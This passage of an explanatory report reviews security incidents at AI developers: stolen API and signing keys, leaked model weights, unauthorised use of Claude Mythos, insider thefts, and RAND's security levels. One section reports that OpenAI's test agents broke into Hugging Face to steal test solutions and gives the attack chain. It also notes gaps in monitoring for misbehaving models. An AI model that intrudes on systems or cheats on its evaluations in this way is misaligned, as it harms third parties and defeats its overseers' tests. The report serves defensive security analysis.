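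Some users may not have known they had LiteLLM, because a tool for building AI agents can install it as a dependency. LiteLLM's developers told affected users to replace every credential on the machine, but a company that didn't know it was affected had no reason to do so.

This kind of attack can spread because a stolen credential may give access to another package's publishing account. The theft from Trivy's users led to the theft from LiteLLM's users, and each of those users could have had customers of its own. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to produce training data for AI developers, suffered a breach after the LiteLLM compromise. Outsiders later used Mercor data to access Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

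### Microsoft's stolen signing key

A stolen signing key can give an attacker access to every customer's account, rather than the single account an API key opens. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own login tokens and read other people's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations and concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable.

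Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for its consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but didn't. Its system for business accounts replaced old keys automatically, but staff still had to replace consumer keys by hand. In 2021 this manual work contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no automatic alert for a key that had been active too long.

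The old key was for consumer accounts and shouldn't have given access to government email. But at customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing the active keys for consumer and business accounts in one shared list. It hadn't properly updated the software that programs used to check tokens, so some programs, including business email, accepted tokens signed with either kind of key. Anyone with the old key could therefore open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

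Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, began reading victims' email in May 2023. It compromised 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts worldwide. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board doesn't estimate the financial loss.

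#### A customer noticed first

The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June, using a log that recorded access to individual emails. Microsoft charged extra for this log, and few if any of the other victims had bought it. State's analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway.

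Microsoft at first suspected ordinary stolen passwords or compromised devices. About ten days later it found that someone else had been signing tokens with its key. It revoked the key, and almost immediately saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes through phishing. Revocation also helped the investigation, because Microsoft no longer signed anything with the key, so any further use had to come from the group.

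#### How the key was stolen is unknown

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations. In September 2023 it published the one it considered most likely, that the key had ended up in a file saved after a computer crash and the group had found it there. It later admitted it had no evidence that such a file contained the key. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the theft had happened.

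Microsoft knew of one earlier break-in by the same group, Storm-0558. After buying Affirmed Networks in 2020, Microsoft gave one of its engineers a Microsoft login without discovering that the group had already compromised the engineer's device. Between April and August 2021, the group used that access to enter Microsoft's network and look for documents about identity systems. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are probably connected but has no direct evidence.

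If that is when the group took the key, retiring it on schedule would have made it useless before the theft. The group might have taken a newer key instead, but with regular replacement that key would probably have expired before May 2023. So the failure to retire the key mattered even though we don't know how it leaked.

One of the 46 explanations was that the group had a quantum computer that could work out the private key. The board's report doesn't rule this out, but it seems very unlikely. A group with such a computer would presumably have worked out a current business key and used it to get into government email directly, without needing an old consumer key and a separate software flaw.

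Under the five-part scheme, the way in is unknown. Poor key handling kept the stolen key usable, and a software flaw extended its reach from consumer accounts to organisations. The flaw would have been harmless without the key, which was enough on its own to let the thieves read personal email.

### Which failure came first

The table gives each case's entry point separately from the later mistakes that made the damage worse.

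| Case | Way in | What made it worse | Who or what revealed it | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software flaw | Work key on a personal server, no spending limit | METR staff, after three weeks of use | Credits worth about $600,000 |
| AWS account described by FortiGuard | Probably key handling | Key with full powers and no expiry date | Not stated | Not stated |
| AWS account described by Sysdig | Key handling | A permission that led to full control | Not stated | Not stated |
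| Mexican software company | Unknown | Nothing stopped the spending | Surge in usage | Bill of $82,314 |
| LiteLLM | Access control | Long-lived publishing credentials | Not stated | Credentials exposed at perhaps 2,500 organisations |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Key never retired, flaw in token checks | The State Department's log | Email of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |

Poor key handling was the first failure in one case and probably in a second. At METR and LiteLLM, a different failure came first and then exposed a credential. How the last two cases began has not been established. Poor key handling started the theft or made it worse in five of the six cases, and may have done so in the sixth, the Mexican company, if its developers published the key by accident. Similarly, in Verizon's figures, stolen credentials are involved in many more breaches than they start.

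The cases also differ in which part of key handling failed. Storage was the problem at METR and in Sysdig's case, while Microsoft failed to replace an old key. None of the victims is known to have lost a key because it was easy to guess, which is consistent with how rarely thefts result from badly generated keys.

A defender could have prevented the theft at METR by fixing the login check or by having the researcher keep the key elsewhere. Someone could cite the second fix to object that the table is unfair to the old claim, but the first fix would also have been enough.

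### Why these cases became public

We can't tell from six cases how often key handling comes first. Collecting more published cases wouldn't solve the problem, because victims and security companies publish a small, unusual selection of thefts.

Case reports probably overrepresent expensive thefts. LLMjacking produces a large bill, so the account's owner usually finds out eventually. If a thief uses a stolen key to read a company's files, or runs a model only occasionally, the bill may hardly change and the theft may never be investigated. METR had free credits, so it did not get the usual warning from a bill, and the theft went on for three weeks.

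The investigators' clients aren't typical either. Google's figures come from incidents that Mandiant responded to, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, and a company is more likely to hire outside investigators after losing $1 million than after losing $500. Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and Fortinet, Sysdig and CrowdStrike all sell protection against attacks like these. Their accounts may well be accurate, but these companies have little reason to write about a theft that their products couldn't have detected.

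It is also hard to tell how fast LLMjacking is growing. A Google analyst quoted by Infor.pl said his team had seen only a few cases at the start of 2026, but that a criminal market had since emerged. Google also found that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums had more than doubled during the year, which suggests that demand rose. But some of the increase in cases could be because more investigators are looking for them.

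METR chose to publish its mistakes in unusual detail. Many companies would have good commercial reasons not to, especially if they had lost no customer data. The details of Microsoft's case became public because the victims included senior US officials and a government board investigated. Even then, Microsoft left its mistaken explanation online for more than six months. It told the board in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would.

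## Case reports of leaked weights and unauthorised access to models

News reports often describe any break-in at an AI company as a theft of its AI. It helps to separate three outcomes, because they differ in how much the developer can repair:

- Someone copies the weight file, and the developer can't get it back.
- Someone uses the model without permission, but the weights stay where they are. The developer can end this by withdrawing access.
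- Someone enters the systems around the model, such as code stores, chat channels or machines that process data. The intruder may learn how the developer builds its models, or find a route to the weights.

### Has anyone stolen a leading closed model?

No developer has publicly confirmed that outsiders broke in and copied the weights of a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day, which its developer doesn't offer for download). A long Reuters investigation of OpenAI's security, which The Indian Express carried in late 2026, describes intruders reaching chat channels, staff accounts and source code at OpenAI and Anthropic, but mentions no theft of weights at either company.

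The nearest confirmed case involved NovelAI, a much smaller company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making images. In October 2022 it said that intruders had broken into its code repositories. Its image models were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. NovelAI had built them on Stable Diffusion, a public model, so they had cost far less to make than a frontier language model.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only moderate evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer would have to notice the transfer or find the copy later. A state that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to reveal it. Developers also don't always disclose breaches they know about. In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal chat and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI told its employees that year, but the public learned of it only when the New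 York Times reported it in July 2024.

A thief who sold access to a stolen model would run more risk of detection, because users can sometimes recognise a model by its answers. People identified a leaked Mistral model this way in 2024.

### Two models that recipients passed on

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. It gave the files to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to all four models on the message board 4chan. Torrents are a form of file sharing in which everyone who downloads a file also supplies it to others. Nobody has publicly identified the person, who presumably got the files from Meta as an approved researcher or from someone who had.

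The whole set came to about 220 gigabytes, which would take roughly three minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit connection. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but a torrent has no central server to switch off. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the files to about a quarter of their size. RAND's later planning advice takes this kind of compression into account.

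Better key handling wouldn't have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta could encrypt the files in transit but researchers needed readable weights to use them. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, so the lasting harm to the company was probably small. A developer that sells access to its model would lose much more from a similar leak.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu, with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral sold only through an API. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was the company's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that it was an old model Mistral had trained from Llama 2 and distributed quite openly.

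People found the leaked copy useful even though it stored the weights at reduced precision. Mensch also said it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show which copy a leaked file came from. A watermark may deter a customer's staff from leaking a file, but it doesn't stop a leaked file from working. Mistral didn't insist on having Miqu removed, and Mensch suggested instead that the uploader might credit the company.

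A developer that hands over a weight file has to rely on the recipient's staff not to leak it. If Mistral had given the customer only an API key, the employee could still have leaked the key, but Mistral could have revoked it. Confidential computing is another way to reduce this reliance.

### Microsoft's link to 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI researchers exposed private data while sharing models they meant to be public. They put the models in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and published a download link on GitHub. In June 2023, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found that the link gave access to the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data. The data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages.

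The link contained a shared access signature, a token that Azure customers can create themselves. The customer specifies what the holder may do and until when, then signs these terms with the storage account's secret key. When someone uses the token, Azure checks the signature and enforces the terms. Azure keeps no list of these tokens, so an administrator can't look up which ones exist. Revoking a single token of the type Microsoft used means replacing the account's key, which also disables every other token signed with it.

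This token gave full control of the account, although downloading a model requires only permission to read. Anyone with the link could have deleted files or replaced a model with a version containing malicious code, because some of the model files were in a format that can run code when loaded. Microsoft first published the link in July 2020 with a token set to expire in October 2021. That month, someone extended the expiry date to October 2051.

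Microsoft revoked the token two days after Wiz reported it, and said that no customer data had been exposed. The exposure lasted almost three years, but neither company reported that anyone had used the link to steal data. The first failure is best classed as access control, because Microsoft's staff meant to publish the credential but gave it too much access. The 30-year extension was bad key handling, and would have kept the account open long after everyone had forgotten the link.

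### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave only selected companies and non-profits access to its model Claude Mythos because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people was using the model. According to Tom's Hardware's retelling of the report, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's services. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming of earlier models, which it knew from data stolen in the Mercor breach. The worker's existing access was then enough to reach the model, and colleagues were able to use it too.

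Companies name their systems in predictable ways so that their own staff can find them. Kerckhoffs's principle applies to these addresses as it does to ciphers, so an outsider who guesses one should still need permission to use the system. The server should have checked whether the contractor's account was allowed to use this model. Either it didn't check, or the account had permission for more models than the contractor's work required. The group may also have been able to reach other unreleased Anthropic models, which would fit either explanation.

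The contractor's worker misused legitimate access that extended further than it should have, so the breach was an access-control failure with an insider's help. Tom's Hardware concludes from the case that social engineering, or deceiving people, has arguably always been the weakest link in security, but nobody in its account deceives an Anthropic employee.

The group reportedly used Mythos only for simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Monitoring for dangerous requests would have missed this. Comparing the accounts that used Mythos with the list of approved customers might have caught it on the first day, if the contractor's account wasn't on the list.

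The group used the model without authorisation, but nothing in the account suggests that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could end the access by changing the permissions. The harm depended on what the group did before then, and a criminal gang with the same access could have spent those days looking for flaws in other companies' software.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face stores models and datasets for many AI developers, so an intruder there could reach many companies' files. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in carried out entirely by AI agents. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own models, which it had been testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

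The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on their test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later technical timeline from Hugging Face, which concludes that the agents inferred the site might hold the solutions and set out to steal them.

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload. A program called a worker handles each job, and it runs on a machine called a node. Nodes are grouped into clusters. The agents moved outwards from one worker:

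| Position | How the agents got there | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Processing worker | They uploaded a dataset that made the worker run their code | A foothold on the node |
| Node | They extended their control from the worker to the machine | Credentials for cloud services and clusters |
| Several internal clusters | They used the credentials from the node | Apparently, the internal datasets |

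Two flaws let them take over the worker. One was in a feature that let a dataset include its own loading program, which the worker then ran. The other let text in a dataset's settings act as instructions. Both are software flaws, although the first is close to a design decision, because the feature was meant to run strangers' programs.

The agents used credentials on the node to get from one machine into several clusters. A node that processes strangers' files is among the company's most likely to be taken over, so it should hold as few credentials as possible. It needs some to collect its work and save the results, but if those had given access to nothing else, the agents would have needed another flaw to get further. Hugging Face hasn't explained in its disclosure why credentials for internal clusters were accessible from the node. LiteLLM's build system had a similar fault.

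The attack ran from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, or roughly 160 an hour, and that most of them failed. Because AI agents don't tire, they can keep trying despite a high failure rate. The agents spread through the clusters over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response to this attack was slower.

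Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, but it found no sign that they had tampered with public models or its published software. One of the company's engineers said the agents ran every destructive command to the cloud service in a test mode that only simulates the result.

Hugging Face wasn't the only victim. OpenAI reported that its models had entered four accounts on four public services. The agents also used a server that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to the internet without a login, and they launched the main attack from it. Modal's own systems weren't breached.

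#### Revocation helped to identify the intruder

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The revocations unexpectedly helped OpenAI link the incident to its own, as Willison (2026) describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July, while investigating its own incident, OpenAI began revoking credentials that its agents had collected. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some that belonged to Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

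The investigation itself put credentials at risk. Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse the record of the attack, which contained stolen credentials. It first tried commercial models through an API, but they refused much of the work because the record was full of attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly downloadable weights, on its own machines, so this analysis did not send the credentials outside the company.

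OpenAI afterwards encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, and cut off its researchers' access. This was an easy case for encrypting weights because OpenAI had also switched the model off, so no server needed the key.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

An employee may already have access to files that an outside intruder would have to find a way to reach. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that train its AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, shortly before he left the company, he downloaded them to his own computer.

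According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Ding took designs for Google's AI chips, for a networking component, and for the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He didn't take model weights. Someone with these secrets still has to build the machines and train a model, which costs far more than running a stolen model.

Accounts of the case differ on how much Ding took and why, partly because the legal outcome changed during 2026. In January, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that a jury had convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August. The judge ruled that the evidence was too weak to show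 that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

Ding's seven trade-secret convictions stand for now, though he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. The judge found the claim that he stole for China unproven, but Reuters' later investigation of OpenAI still describes him as convicted of stealing on behalf of China and doesn't mention the August ruling.

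The reported number of files also varies. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives more than 500, and the 2025 indictment gives more than 1,000. At the trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages.

Encryption did not prevent this theft, because Google's systems decrypted the documents for an employee who was entitled to read them. The original indictment said he had copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which made the transfers harder to spot. It also said Google discovered the uploads only in late December 2023, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

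Limits on outgoing data would have done little to stop Ding. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about six megabytes, which could be sent out in 15 hours even under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. A terabyte of weights is more than 100,000 times larger. A developer can therefore make weights much harder for an insider to take than documents, so Ding's success with documents doesn't show that he could have taken a model.

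### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Cameras allegedly showed Alfozan near the conference room, which he had no authority to use, nearly a dozen times in September. The room had no camera then, but after OpenAI installed one, it allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he used an office software tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars.

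In a later court filing, dated 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI, many of which might reveal trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that he appeared to have uploaded some recordings to the file-sharing service Dropbox, and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership. Prosecutors also said in the filing that he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government. His lawyer says he has no special or secret ties to that government.

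Prosecutors haven't charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets. In the week before his 24 November bail hearing, they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had done either or acted for a foreign government. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, prosecutors said at the hearing that his computer held trade-secret material, but the judge agreed to release him on bail and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, and his lawyers plan to ask for more time.

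OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, the case shows a limit of technical protection, because encryption does not protect secrets that people discuss in a room. A recording could help someone who later tried to steal weights, for instance by revealing who has access to them. But nobody has alleged that Alfozan was planning such a theft.

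### How much OpenAI's staff could see

After the arrest, several former employees told Reuters that the discovery hadn't surprised them. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about lax security since before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their main complaint was that anyone with access to the single repository holding most of OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

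OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain the weights or other critical details of its models, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. Both accounts could be true, because staff could have had wide access to code while the weights were better protected. The warnings are therefore good evidence about access to OpenAI's code, but little evidence about how well it protected the weights.

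The sources are anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms, but OpenAI's actions support their accounts. The company has restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three people said it hadn't done before. One person said an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

The security company Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. An ordinary employee's account was evidently enough to reach the code. If each employee had been able to open only the code for their own projects, a stolen account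 would have exposed much less.

Reuters points out that the repository was so large and tangled that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything in it. An AI agent can now search it quickly. Access that seemed tolerable in 2022 is therefore more dangerous today, even if OpenAI has not changed who can read the code. The code may also make stolen weights easier to use, because it can show how they fit together.

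Anthropic has had a security problem with its internal chat, as OpenAI did in 2023. In late October 2026 a security startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic confirmed a breach and said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic records of user accounts. The claim about model details comes from Cathedral alone.

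Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competing AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Broad access helps researchers find mistakes in each other's work and pick up ideas, which may explain why it lasted so long despite the warnings.

### The way into each case

How access was gained has not been publicly established in four of the 11 cases in the table. Of the other seven, four involved people with legitimate access to the files or the building, if the charge against Alfozan is true. Two resulted from access control failures and one from a software flaw. Bad key handling wasn't clearly the initial failure in any case, although it made two worse, at Microsoft and Hugging Face. Some of the unexplained break-ins may well have begun with a stolen password.

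Key handling played a smaller part in these few cases than in the thefts of API credentials. This makes sense for the weight files, because Meta and Mistral had willingly given readable copies to the leakers or their employers. It may not hold for an outsider trying to steal a closed model, who would first have to get past the credentials that protect it.

| Case | Outcome | Way in | What enlarged the damage |
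|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights copied | Unknown | Copies spread by file sharing |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights copied | People: a recipient passed them on | Copies spread by file sharing |
| Miqu, 2024 | Weights copied | People: a customer's employee | Still useful at reduced precision |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Model used | Access control, with an insider's help | Predictable names, data from an earlier breach |
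| Microsoft storage, 2020–23 | Systems exposed, no known theft | Access control | Full control of the account, expiry in 2051, passwords in backups |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Systems entered | Software flaw | Credentials for several clusters within reach of one node |
| Google (Ding), 2022–23 | Documents copied | People: an employee | Google didn't notice the uploads for over a year |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Conversations recorded | People: an employee (alleged) | No camera in the room |
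| OpenAI chat, 2023 | Systems entered | Unknown | Technical details in channels open to all staff |
| OpenAI staff accounts, 2026 | Systems entered | Unknown | One repository for most of the code |
| Anthropic chat, 2026 | Systems entered, extent disputed | Unknown | Unknown |

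## Expert estimates and security reviews of AI developers

No developer has confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights, so nobody can count such thefts and rank their causes. Researchers can instead ask people who attack or defend computer systems what a thief could do. RAND interviewed 32 such experts for its 2024 study, which introduced the five security levels. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in national security. The rest came from the security industry, had worked in AI earlier, or studied insider threats.

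### How RAND made its estimates

RAND's team collected attack methods from the interviews and published sources. It kept a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system. It also kept a few that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. The final list has 38 methods, which RAND calls attack vectors.

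The evidence includes ordinary breaches, such as the one at LastPass, a password manager. It began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw in a media program that the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. One such case was enough to put an attack method on the list, so the list shows which methods are possible but not how common they are.

The experts then rated each method from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. Each rating represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would require other methods too.

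These ratings are rough judgements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave a range or a remark instead of a number. RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. A leading AI developer is presumably better defended than the imagined victim, so the scores would be too high for it. But an attacker can try more than once. A method with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 64 percent chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

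### Where the 38 methods fall

Sorted by the five failure points instead of RAND's own nine categories, the methods look like this:

| Failure point | Methods | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 2 at most | Weak encryption or login methods, deliberate back doors |
| Software flaw | 7 | Flaws in ordinary programs, in the access-control system and in AI software |
| Key handling | 3 | Guessed passwords, exposed credentials, stolen secrets that a protocol relies on |
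| Access control | 4 | Wrong settings, badly protected copies, weaker ways to log in, gaining extra permissions |
| People | 6 | Deception, bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired |
| None: physical access and hardware | 10 | Break-ins, planted devices, wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment |
| None: suppliers | 4 | Tampered code or equipment, vendors who hold information |
| None: the model's answers | 2 | Rebuilding or imitating a model by questioning it |

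Some of the placements are debatable. Both methods in the first row also cover products that implement sound mathematics badly, so the true number for algorithms could be zero. RAND's category for compromised credentials has four entries because it includes deception and gaining extra permissions. If those two are added to the three under key handling, five of the 38 methods concern credentials.

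Five of the 38 methods involve credentials, but that count doesn't measure how often credentials lead to theft. "Military takeover" and "exploitation of exposed credentials" count as one method each, although scanners find exposed credentials by the million. The finding that 16 of the 38 methods fit none of the five failure points is more useful. Those five points cover most published breaches, but an attacker determined to get one particular set of weights may send someone to the building or tamper with a supplier's equipment.

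### What a state can do that a criminal can't

RAND's five classes of attacker correspond to its five security levels. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can, and each level includes all the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who try targets at random | Two or more proofs of identity at login, regular software updates |
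| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, physical security keys for sensitive work, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, searches for planted devices, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can each run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four layers |
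| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely separate network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against, so the levels show roughly how capable an attacker must be to use each method. Amateurs and ordinary criminals depend on weak passwords, phishing and unpatched software. Employees, planted devices and suppliers become serious concerns at SL3. At SL4, the concerns also include investors who might pressure the company, hardware flaws, and attackers who know of many undisclosed software flaws. RAND's experts thought eight of the 38 attack methods were probably feasible only for state-level attackers.

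A state may still prefer a simple method such as a leaked password, if it works, because each use of a secret software flaw risks revealing a tool it could have used elsewhere. Storm-0558 read US officials' email with a signing key that Microsoft should have retired two years earlier. Unlike most other attackers, a state has other ways in once the defender has fixed the passwords.

The old claim about keys fits RAND's account best when the developer is careless, because bad key handling gives almost any attacker an easy way in. A developer that handles keys well will stop many criminals, but a state can still get in through the developer's staff, suppliers or hardware. RAND warns that extra spending on one category of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another.

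The experts agreed much more about criminals than about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 defences would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about signals leaked from equipment, how many people can safely have access to weights, and whether limits on outgoing data work. Concern about insiders was one of the few points they agreed on.

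Secrecy may explain part of the disagreement. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, and an engineer at an AI company may never have seen the evidence a former intelligence officer is relying on. The estimates are therefore least certain for advanced state attackers, who matter most to the security of weights.

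### Know-how is harder to contain than a file

A rival that learns how to train an equally good model doesn't need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 methods of attack and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker.

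A developer can restrict a weight file, which is very large, to a few machines, but an insight may be in source code, a chat message, a test result and several people's heads at once. A few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to pass it on, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Limits on outgoing data would do little to prevent that, just as they would have done little to stop Linwei Ding from taking documents from Google.

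Encryption also protects techniques less well than it protects weights. An inference server can use weights without any employee reading them, but researchers have to understand a technique to work on it, and they can take that knowledge to a competitor. However, a thief who has only the techniques must still train a model.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which lets each person see only the insights their work requires. RAND says many developers may already have most of the measures at the lower levels, because these are close to normal industry practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, close vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work and travel. RAND leaves developers to decide which insights deserve these protections by weighing the insights' value against the cost.

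Babel's *FT*, a summary of a July 2025 Financial Times article, describes a compartmentalisation policy at OpenAI that staff called "tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, project members had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in shared office space. The company also kept much of its technology on computers with no internet connection. To protect its weights, it blocked every outgoing connection unless someone had specifically approved it.

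This seems to conflict with the later complaints about OpenAI's shared code repository. Both accounts may be accurate if the tents had good rules for conversations about the few most secret projects, while much of the remaining work was in the repository, where the rules for code were weak.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate on RAND's scale

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which draws on Reuters, the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify them, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

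Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). The article adds that their defences may work against criminals but could fail against skilled state hackers. If Rosen is right, the article is too optimistic about criminals. SL3 is the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so a company that falls short of it may have gaps against both.

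The report carried extra weight because the US National Security Agency had warned earlier that week that discoveries by AI companies threatened encryption now in use. A model that can make such discoveries is worth more to a foreign intelligence agency, which could obtain the discoveries by stealing the model.

A rating on RAND's scale is an inexact measure of a company's security. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, although Daily Sabah calls them widely accepted standards. Because the levels are cumulative, one missing measure could keep a company below SL3 even if it had others from SL4. For example, Anthropic's two-person rule for access to weights is the kind of control RAND puts at SL3, while its early limits on outgoing data resemble a measure at SL4. Without seeing the assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether a company described as "just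 below SL3" has one unfinished programme or a serious weakness.

#### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic has conceded much of the criticism. According to Free Press Journal, its August 2026 risk report acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. This agrees with the anonymous ratings and is better evidence than they are, because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness. Anthropic also said that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. That may be true, but Anthropic can't see inside its competitors' systems, and the claim makes its own position look better. After the Financial Times report, Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights.

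The risk report also describes gaps in monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on it, notes that "offline" monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive groups of machines. This monitoring is part of Anthropic's defence against misbehaving AI models, but the same gap might let an employee who used an AI agent to look for secrets go undetected.

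In one incident in the risk report, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models that weren't part of their work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the incident through an outside tip in April 2026 and then contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

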